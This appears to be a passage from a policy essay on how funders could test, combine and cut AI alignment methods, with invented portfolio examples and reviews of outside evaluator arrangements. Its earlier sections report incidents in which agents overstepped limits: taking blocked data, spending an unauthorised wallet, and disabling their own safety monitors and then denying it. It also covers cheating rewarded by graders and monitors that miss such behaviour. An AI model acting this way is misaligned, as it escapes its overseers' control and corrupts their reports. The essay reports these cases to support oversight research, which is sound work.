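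Harms is right that there would be a first time, but it could differ a little or a lot from the time before. A space probe goes from the laboratory to deep space in one step, while a new model may differ only slightly from its predecessor. Hubinger and the commenters on his essay disagreed about how to measure this difference. Hubinger argued that the gap between generations is growing, and cited the length of the tasks that models can complete and AI companies' revenue, both of which have grown exponentially. One commenter, who had worked on an index that combines many benchmarks, replied that the index rises roughly linearly, and that the logarithm of task length does too. None of these measures shows how much harder the next model will be to supervise.

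Hubinger also raises the possibility that developers might learn to detect misalignment reliably and still have no good way to remove it. This would undermine correction even if every failure were visible and survivable. If developers train a model until the detector stops reporting a problem, they may only teach the model to get past the detector.

### What the published incidents revealed

Developers can still learn from failures that fall well short of catastrophe. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October 2026. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. Several involved unreleased models in training or testing, so companies can learn from their own use of models as well as from public release.

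In one of the June cases, an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had blocked its request. Its written reasoning included several questions about whether this was ethical. Another AI model graded the work and marked some of the responses correct, which gives investigators a fairly specific possible cause to examine. Yoshua Bengio has argued, about the Hugging Face break-in, that when a grader misses cheating, it rewards the behavior and makes it more likely to happen again.

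To confirm that suspicion, OpenAI would have to train similar models, some with a worse grader and some with a better one, and compare them. Instead, in response to this and other incidents, it improved its grading, tightened security, extended its monitoring and blocked live internet access during training and testing. Making all these changes at once was sensible for safety, but if such incidents stop, nobody will know how much the better grading contributed.

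In a second June case, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family paid from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. It considered whether it had permission, then decided that the money was "effectively abandoned" because anyone could find the wallet's details. The model clearly recognised the ethical question, as Mythos 5 usually did when AISI asked about its attack. But its recorded reasoning cannot show which part of its training should have prevented the payment.

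OpenAI found the payment only in September. In another case, an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June, and nobody told the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Delays like these weaken the case for gradual deployment, because a developer may finish training the next model before learning from the last one.

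Two cases from October reached the public within three weeks. CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* describes an agent that had been told not to send chat messages and took this as permission to switch off alerts to OpenAI's security team. Three days later, an agent copying code from another project removed its own monitor, then told the programmer it had not. OpenAI says it has no "satisfying explanation". It is trying to find out whether the agents followed instructions overzealously or tend to evade monitoring. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company is building tests for the second possibility.

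The two explanations call for different remedies. A model that misread its instructions may only need clearer training on what they cover. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, points out that a simple text filter won't stop a model that intentionally subverts its controls, because the model will find a way around it. A manager who doesn't know which explanation is right could easily spend money on the wrong remedy.

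A manager also cannot use the 19 cases to rank methods by how often they fail. OpenAI warns that its reports describe individual instances and are not evidence of how common misalignment is, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. To calculate a rate, the manager would need to know how many tasks the models did and what share of the failures OpenAI noticed.

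### Why an incident rarely identifies the method that failed

When rare side effects appeared after the COVID-19 vaccines were approved, doctors usually knew which vaccine each patient had received and roughly how many people had received it. A released AI model combines many alignment methods. Its developer may have trained it on human feedback and written principles, then added standing instructions, filters and monitors. OpenAI describes these as layers, all of which would have to fail for an accident to happen. Layering makes accidents less likely but their causes harder to trace, because several methods have failed together. When no accident happens, the developer cannot tell which method prevented one.

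OpenAI ran into this difficulty when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in. It identified four contributing patterns: cheating to raise a score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. One of the training runs behind the main model involved had rewarded complex cheating, which became more common during the run. OpenAI says only that this "may have contributed". The missing safeguards also mattered. When OpenAI later tested the models with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, their tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

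Anthropic got closer to isolating a cause. It investigated four incidents, separate from AISI's, in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises that were supposed to be offline. Its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment this severe. In the worst incident, Mythos 5 kept explaining away evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and found no single root cause for it.

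But Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5 before release. The first included some early exercises that taught the model to respect boundaries, for example by giving it an impossible task and rewarding it only for accepting failure. The second left out these exercises and penalised unnecessary questions to the user. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was no larger than Anthropic had seen between past training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic released it.

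After the incidents, Anthropic went back to a midpoint in Mythos 5's training and continued from there with a wider set of these exercises. It then scored biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The midpoint model averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1, and the retrained version averaged 2.8. Anthropic is now reasonably confident that removing the exercises was a mistake.

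This is unusually good evidence about a training method because both branches began from the same model. It is imperfect because the new branch had more exercises than the version Anthropic rejected, and the scores come from simulated situations graded by another AI model. The incident showed Anthropic which behaviour to measure, but not which method was missing. The comparison between branches then indicated what kind of training reduced that behaviour.

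Monitors are much easier to assess after an incident, because a developer can run them on the record of what happened. One of Anthropic's monitors would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it too accepted the model's written claims that everything was simulated. The same monitor flagged about half of the actions when the written reasoning was removed. A manager could act on this result without training another model.

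### Getting more from each release

Gradual deployment could better take the place of the missing test if evidence from different deployments were comparable. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had documented 44 incidents across several companies by May 2026. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to be able to rerun the models involved, search the training data for similar behaviour, and remove parts of the data to see what changes. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

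Researchers can also test a suspected cause by adding it. Anthropic trained a version of Opus 4.8 in settings that encouraged cheating, then put it through a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. The model attacked in 38% of runs, while eight of Anthropic's ordinary models never did. This supports Bengio's suspicion about rewarded cheating, at least for a model deliberately trained to cheat.

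Testing methods by removing them gets expensive because each combination needs its own version of the model. With five methods, a developer needs 32 versions to try every combination, or six to compare the full set with each method removed in turn. Starting the versions from a shared, partly trained model, as Anthropic did, saves a lot of training. But the six-version comparison would miss methods that can substitute for each other. If either of two methods is enough to prevent a failure, removing only one won't cause the failure, so both will look useless.

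A developer could also release two versions to similar groups of users and count failures. Suppose one method halves the failure rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs enough tasks to expect about 47 failures from the worse version and 24 from the better one. If the worse version fails once in a million tasks, each version has to do about 47 million tasks. At ten million tasks a day per group, this would take less than five days.

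This comparison is practical for a model that flatters users or deletes their files, provided the developer notices the failures. Nobody would run it for a catastrophic harm, because it would require about 71 catastrophes. Gradual deployment therefore works best for ranking methods on common, mild failures. The ranking may differ for rare, severe failures, as Butler and Finelli noted about software.

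Noticing failures is difficult. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of its hacking tests and missed one of the four incidents. It found that incident, which dated from January, in August, then scanned roughly 481 million records and found no others as serious. Written reasoning helped investigators in most of these cases, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's tests showed a substantial decline in how much GPT-6 Astra's reasoning reveals about possible misbehaviour.

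Other developers can learn from an incident only if they hear about it. In September OpenAI promised to publish cases systematically, including harmless ones, so that others could test its explanations and improve on its remedies. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) quotes the company admitting that its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc. Global News reports that OpenAI had acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders reported them. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune that US transparency laws would not cover these events and that voluntary disclosure "has its limits".

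A developer also needs a rule for when to stop. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, criticised the 2025 statement for subtly favouring release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The pause described in July 2026 shows that OpenAI will sometimes stop on weaker evidence, but only its own staff could use that model. Withdrawing a product that customers depend on would be much harder.

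### Smaller steps and less competition

Some alignment researchers accept most of Wentworth's argument but think people can influence how well iteration works. If developers increased capability in smaller steps, what they learned from one model would be more likely to apply to the next. They could also test stronger models in confined settings where a failure would be survivable. Hammond proposed using secure government facilities for this and requiring outside audits of models incrementally more powerful than GPT-4.

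Smaller steps would make incidents easier to trace only if developers also changed fewer methods at a time. A company that makes a model slightly more capable while replacing half of its alignment training will still not know which change caused an incident.

The researchers who propose smaller steps say political and economic competition would have to ease considerably first. Competitive pressure also affects decisions within a single company, as when Anthropic chose the more usable version of Mythos 5. Anthropic says it will not accept this sort of compromise as it trains more powerful models, but a company that keeps such a promise may lose customers to competitors that haven't made one.

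In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that companies slow down together to allow time to understand the new risks. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Microsoft supported the proposal, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026). OpenAI had by then put its largest planned training run on hold while it tested smaller ones, and reported significant costs and delays to its research. It could do that alone for a while, but to keep every step small for years, it would need its competitors to do the same and some way to check that they had.

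## How could a manager fund, combine and cut alignment approaches anyway?

A research funder has little control over how fast companies build AI, but it can decide which alignment approaches to pay for, what evidence to ask their teams for, and what to do when the evidence is bad.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it, and a manager could start the same way. Carlsmith asks whether AI systems could safely take over alignment research, but someone managing human teams also has to tell good work from bad. In the easiest cases, a single number has to improve, such as how often a model cheats on its tasks. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, people check ideas against experiments or, in mathematics, against proofs. In conceptual research, they can only think and argue about a claim before they have to act on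 it. Carlsmith's examples include threat models, safety cases and attempts to define what an agent is.

Carlsmith is most hopeful about alignment research that relies on experiments, because scientists have a good record of reaching agreement through experiments and proofs, while philosophers and forecasters disagree for decades. Researchers can study both a model's behaviour and its internal activity, and unlike biologists, they can repeat an experiment as fast as computers allow. But if the first stage of training produced models that scheme, researchers might have to repeat that very expensive stage many times to learn how to prevent scheming.

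Some researchers object that experiments depend on concepts too, because people often fail to measure what they think they are measuring. Even a precise test of deception might mostly measure whether a model plays along with a story. Carlsmith accepts part of this objection, since he regards even a safety case built from experiments as partly conceptual.

A manager could allow for the objection by sorting the claims within an approach, rather than the whole approach, by the kind of evidence behind them. In debate, two AI models argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges between them. Mathematicians can try to prove that the honest side wins under idealised rules, and experimenters can measure whether debate helps today's judges. But only argument supports the claim that debate will still help when the debaters are far more able than the judge. Good experiments with today's judges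 do not yet justify much confidence in that claim.

### Agreeing on what failure looks like

Carlsmith does not propose rules for cutting approaches, so a manager would have to infer them from how the bomb and vaccine programmes worked and from the recent experiments on alignment methods.

A manager could most usefully copy the FDA's habit of publishing its pass mark before the large trials began. For each approach, the manager and the team would write down which result would count against it, which test would produce that result, and by what date. Otherwise a disappointed team can almost always argue that the test was unfair, and a manager who has lost interest can find a reason to cut the approach. No written rules will cover everything. Anthropic's agents, for example, cheated in ways that none of its researchers had predicted. The manager should therefore be free to add a rule after seeing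 a problem, but should then apply it to new results from every approach, including the favourites.

A clear failure in a test can justify cutting an approach, but a pass should only keep it in the portfolio. For example, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for hidden misbehaviour, trained two models to read and reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the rate at which one of them, o3, withheld or distorted relevant information fell from 13% to 0.4%. If the rate had stayed at 13%, a manager would have had a strong reason to drop the method. The fall is a good reason to keep funding it but weaker evidence that it works, because OpenAI warns that the models may also have got better at recognising tests.

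Cutting an approach after a single failed test would be too harsh, because the risk of losing a good approach grows with each review. In the earlier invented example, a working approach failed its test 10% of the time. If it faced five such reviews, with independent errors, its chance of surviving all five would be 0.9⁵, or 59%. If each review instead used two independent tests, and the manager cut an approach only when it failed both, that chance would rise to 95%.

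The gentler rule also funds bad approaches for longer. An approach that doesn't work would pass the first review 51% of the time instead of 30%, though only 3.5% of such approaches would pass all five reviews. The rule is probably still a good choice for research grants, because funding a bad approach by mistake wastes money but harms nobody. It would be a very bad rule for deciding what to deploy, so the manager should keep the two decisions separate.

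### When a method needs a better model

A method may fail today because the models are too weak for it. Debate was proposed in 2018, before researchers had models that could argue well, and Carlsmith points out that several ideas from that period became testable only as AI improved. An early review might have cut them. The Manhattan Project's managers could revive thermal diffusion in 1944 because, luckily for them, the Navy had kept working on it.

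Any team can say its method will work on the next model, so a manager could ask each team to state, before the test, what ability its method needs and how to measure it. If the method then fails on models that lack the ability, the manager moves it into reserve, with enough money to keep a few people, the code and the data together. The team gets another full test when a model with that ability arrives. If the method fails again, the manager ends it. This rule is an inference, and it would not save a method whose inventors can't say what ability it needs.

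### Tests that nobody has tuned to

Teams need tests to develop their methods on, but a manager needs separate tests that weren't used to choose those methods. The agents in Anthropic's experiments repeatedly found methods that did well on one benchmark and poorly on others. Once a manager has used a withheld test to pick a winner, the winner's score is partly luck, so the next review needs a new test.

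AI companies have already done something similar with finished models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's released models, as OpenAI reported that August. More recently, three Google DeepMind researchers described a pilot in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" (quoted in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026). Keeping the prompts secret stops a developer from tuning a model to particular questions, but it doesn't stop the model from recognising that it is being tested.

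Carlsmith proposes more specific tests for methods that help people supervise AI, using questions whose answers the experimenters know but the people being helped do not. Researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can reproduce them with the model's help. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, then check whether an oversight method helps people who missed the mistakes to catch them. For forecasting, they could use events that happened after the model's training data ended.

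Such tests give managers some ground truth even for fairly abstract work. They are less useful if the model is scheming, because it could help honestly when people already know the answer and mislead them when they don't. Carlsmith accepts this limit and treats detecting scheming as a separate problem that researchers also have to solve.

When an approach passes on a small model, a manager should try it on a larger one next, since one of the best methods from Anthropic's April experiment produced no clear gain on a production model. Carlsmith describes a similar way to study how far a model's good behaviour extends. If people can mark physics problems at two levels of difficulty but not at a third, they can train the model on the easiest level, test it on the second, and use the result to predict how it will do on the third. A manager could do the same with model size by asking each team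 to predict its result on the next size up before running the trial. A team that correctly predicts its results for two increases in size deserves more trust about the third than a team whose approach only passed both trials.

### Where the money goes

The vaccine calculation by D'Souza and colleagues showed that a weaker candidate can add more to a portfolio than a stronger one if it fails for different reasons. For alignment, a manager could group approaches by what would make them fail and limit the money in each group. OpenAI, for example, says its results on scheming rely on being able to read and trust the models' written reasoning. A monitor that reads the same reasoning for signs of sabotage relies on this too, so funding both doesn't reduce the risk that models will stop reasoning in words that people can follow.

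There is no agreed list of the ways alignment could fail, so any grouping of approaches will rest partly on argument. But even a rough grouping is a better guide to diversification than the number of named approaches.

Methods that can work together should also be tested together. Critics of combining methods worry that the layers will all miss the same failures and create false confidence. A manager can check for this by testing each method alone and then the combination. Suppose one method leaves a fifth of the failures and another leaves a quarter. If their misses are independent, the two together should leave a twentieth. If many more remain, the methods share a weakness.

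Some combinations of approaches destroy the evidence a manager needs. Carlsmith cites a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, who trained a model against the bad intentions it expressed in its written reasoning. The training hid the model's cheating without removing it. A manager who funds both a training method and a detector should keep the detector out of the training, so that it can still be used to check the result.

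Written rules and withheld tests favour research that produces numbers, so other research could gradually lose its funding. A manager could guard against this by setting aside part of the budget for work that nobody can test yet. Carlsmith notes that analytic philosophers agree fairly well on what counts as a good argument or a strong objection, even when they disagree about the answers. Reviewers could judge theoretical work in the same way, and ask roughly how it might lead to an experiment or a proof.

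The right size for this share depends on the fund's goal. Carlsmith expects that building superintelligence safely will require a lot of conceptual work that nobody can test in time. But he is cautiously optimistic that, without major advances of this kind, people can reach a nearer goal: an AI that does alignment research safely and as well as the best human experts. People who think today's experiments miss the central problem would give theory most of the budget, and no test result available now could prove them wrong.

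The tests need their own budget because, in the earlier example, adding a second independent test helped more than doubling the number of approaches did. Research teams also have little reason to spend their grants on tests that might end their funding.

Finally, the manager has to be free to conclude that no approach is ready. The Manhattan Project and Warp Speed both had to deliver something, and the manager of an alignment fund would face the same pressure. Carlsmith argues that alignment research is valuable even when it fails to solve the problem, because it can produce evidence of danger that persuades people to slow down. But a research fund cannot make a company wait, so its negative findings would matter only if governments or companies had agreed beforehand to act on them.

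### One review of an invented portfolio

Suppose a public fund has $100 million a year, about three times the size of the Alignment Project. It chooses the narrow goal of making coding agents stay within the permissions their users give them, even on long tasks. In its first year it spends $70 million on six approaches and $20 million on tests, and keeps $10 million uncommitted.

An outside team writes 1,000 long coding tasks and keeps them secret. Without any new method, the fund's standard model exceeds its permissions in 200 of them. The fund and its research teams agree that a training method fails if it leaves more than 100 of these breaches. All the figures in the table are invented.

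| Approach | First year | Agreed sign of failure | Result | Decision | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on written rules about permissions | $16m | Over 100 breaches | 40 breaches | Merge | $24m, shared with boundary exercises |
| Boundary exercises, which reward a model for stopping | $12m | Over 100 breaches | 50 breaches | Merge | Shared with written rules |
| Human ratings with AI assistance | $14m | Over 100 breaches | 180 breaches | Cut | $1m |
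| Debate between two models | $12m | Judges gain under 10 percentage points | Accuracy rises from 60% to 62% | Reserve | $3m |
| Monitor of internal activity | $10m | Catches under half of planted faults | Catches 60% | Keep | $20m |
| Theory of how long tasks shape a model's goals | $6m | No testable prediction | One testable prediction | Keep | $6m |

On the tests the ratings team could practise on, its method left 30 breaches in 1,000 tasks, the best of the three training methods, and the team would have won if the manager had looked only at those tests. On the secret tasks the method left 180, and even allowing for chance, the true reduction in breaches is unlikely to be more than about a quarter. A second secret test by a different group gives a similar result. The team had not named any ability that a future model would need for the method to work, so the manager cuts the method. The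 last $1 million pays for publishing the results and storing the code.

Written rules left 40 breaches and boundary exercises left 50, but that difference could easily be chance, so the manager has no good reason to drop boundary exercises. Both methods also cut breaches by more than half on a model ten times larger. When the fund tries them together on the standard model, 20 breaches remain. That is clearly better than either method alone, but twice the 10 that the manager would expect if the two methods' failures were unrelated. The two teams merge, and they will first study those 20 cases and repeat the combination on the larger model.

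Debate has failed by the agreed measure. The judges answered 500 questions with and without it, and their results make a gain of ten points very unlikely. But before the test, the debate team had written that its method needs models that can find a flaw in an expert's argument at least 70% of the time, and the fund's models do so 50% of the time. The manager puts debate in reserve, with $3 million to keep a small team together until a model reaches 70%.

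The internal monitor only just passed. The fund tested it on 60 models with planted faults, after setting it to wrongly flag 1% of sound models. It caught 16 of the 20 faults planted in one way and 14 of the 20 planted in another. When the fund mixed the fault into the model's original training, which is more realistic, the monitor caught only 6 of 20. The manager still doubles the monitor's budget, because it is the only approach in the portfolio that does not rely on a model's behaviour. The team has to spend most of the extra money on the faults the monitor missed, and nobody may use the monitor to train a model.

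In the first year, $42 million of the $70 million spent on approaches went to three that depended on someone correctly marking when a model had exceeded its permissions. The manager therefore sets aside $10 million in the second year for new approaches that don't depend on this. Another $26 million goes to tests, partly to replace the secret tasks, and $10 million again stays uncommitted.

The theory team keeps its $6 million because it produced a prediction that experimenters can check. Two reviewers thought the prediction was important and a third thought it was trivial, a fairly normal split for this kind of work.

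Before the year began, the fund had also set a standard for recommending a method for general use: fewer than one breach in 1,000 tasks. Its best combination has 20, so the manager reports that no method is ready for general use. There were also too few secret tasks to show that a method met the standard, even if it had no breaches. By the rule of three, that would take about 3,000 trials without a breach.

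A sceptic could object that the fund's model may have recognised the tasks as tests, so that the 40 and 50 breaches understate the problem. The manager cannot fully answer this. The review still ruled out the method that had looked best and exposed a blind spot in the monitor, and neither finding depends on trusting a good result.

### Can officials tell good plans from bad?

According to a well-known pessimistic argument, government officials could not run such a review. By this account, they could if researchers understood AI systems well enough to write parts of them by hand and predict their strange errors in advance, and if several teams with those skills had competing theories. Officials could then follow the scientific consensus, as they do elsewhere, and decide which theory deserved a cautious trial.

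On this view, officials in the real world hear many different reassurances. One company says its model rarely uses offensive language, another says its tests find no ability to deceive, and a third plans to have AI systems supervise each other. It may be that nobody understands these systems well enough and none of the plans is adequate, but no company will say so. The people who want to go ahead also have money and status, and an official who cannot explain exactly what is missing will find it hard to keep refusing them. Those who make this argument conclude that people should stop building more powerful AI and look for another route.

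Vannevar Bush faced a similar problem before the Manhattan Project. A letter signed by Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in 1939 that an atomic bomb might be possible, but the government did little for about two years. The physicists who told Bush that the work was urgent also wanted him to fund it, and fission was so new that he had no neutral experts to consult. Bush ordered several reviews and added engineers to the committee to get realistic estimates. The engineers refused to estimate the time or cost because there was too little data. The physicist Arthur Compton finally suggested three to five years and some hundreds of millions of dollars, and nobody objected. His time estimate was about right, but his cost estimate was far too low.

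Bush could not know whether the physicists were right or had been carried away by their own idea, so he waited for some inexpensive experiments on whether a chain reaction would work at all. With hindsight he should have moved sooner, but waiting was reasonable given his uncertainty. An official who hears AI experts contradict each other might likewise do best to pay for small experiments whose results would favour one side or the other.

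The comparison is of limited help because physicists agreed on what a working chain reaction would mean. In alignment, officials could rely on specialists' reports of failure much more than on their reports of success.

The pessimistic argument is also mainly about who may build more powerful AI, where a single false pass might be catastrophic. A research fund has less at stake, because officials who keep funding a useless method lose some money and time and can correct the mistake at the next review. The argument is therefore a strong reason not to treat a fund's approval as a licence to deploy, but a weaker reason not to have the fund.

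### Outside assessors

An official could also leave the technical judgement to outside specialists. Anthropic and OpenAI both began letting such specialists into their companies in late 2026, and the terms they agreed on give some idea of what an outside judge can expect.

Anthropic acted first, in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators get less access, and those at the lowest of three levels need Anthropic's approval to publish.

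Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes what the company looks for in an evaluator, including expertise in how tests can go wrong and no equity in the company. Anthropic still chooses its own evaluators, and some experts think this threatens the evaluators' independence.

METR had already been reviewing how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, under a separate arrangement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating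 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would help other companies speed up too.

This is a fair reason to withhold that particular evidence, but it leaves outsiders relying on METR's word. They have some grounds to do so, because METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic even though it depends on the company for access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

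OpenAI followed in November with four assessors, whom it named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks differ a good deal:

- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months. It will examine whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, including whether their training rewarded this.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes.
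- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it wants to know how well they capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.
- Goodfire will study the inside of models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

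In some respects, OpenAI restricts what evaluators can publish more tightly than Anthropic does. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Transluce cannot publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.

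These terms are still better than the earlier practice. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post before METR could publish it.

Critics compared the November terms with the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside evaluators in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also objects that OpenAI often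 approves the members of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the assessors themselves published most of the terms the article criticises.

Assessors need time as well as access. Three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site and so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' reports often missed key details, were wrong or were very hard to understand. A fund that wants six approaches judged carefully would need to pay for far more human attention than that investigation received.

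None of these assessors is responsible for comparing alignment methods. Transluce comes closest to what a portfolio manager needs, because it is checking whether the tests are any good. Apollo's question about training is also relevant to method, though it concerns one company's models. MINT Research reports that a new Illinois law will require independent audits of the largest developers from January 2028, but the audits will check compliance, not which methods work.

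A public fund would have one advantage over METR and Apollo because it would pay for the research. It could require every grantee to publish full results, including failures, and have people with no stake in any approach write the secret tests. It could also keep donors out of decisions about which projects to fund. According to Business Today, OpenAI accepted this when it gave money to the Alignment Project and said its contribution would not influence which projects were chosen.

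The advantage would shrink at the most important stage, which is testing whether a method works on the most capable models. The fund would have to ask a company for access, and the company would probably want the right to redact the results. A manager should settle those terms before the trial and insist on at least the right to publish whether the method met the standard agreed in advance.
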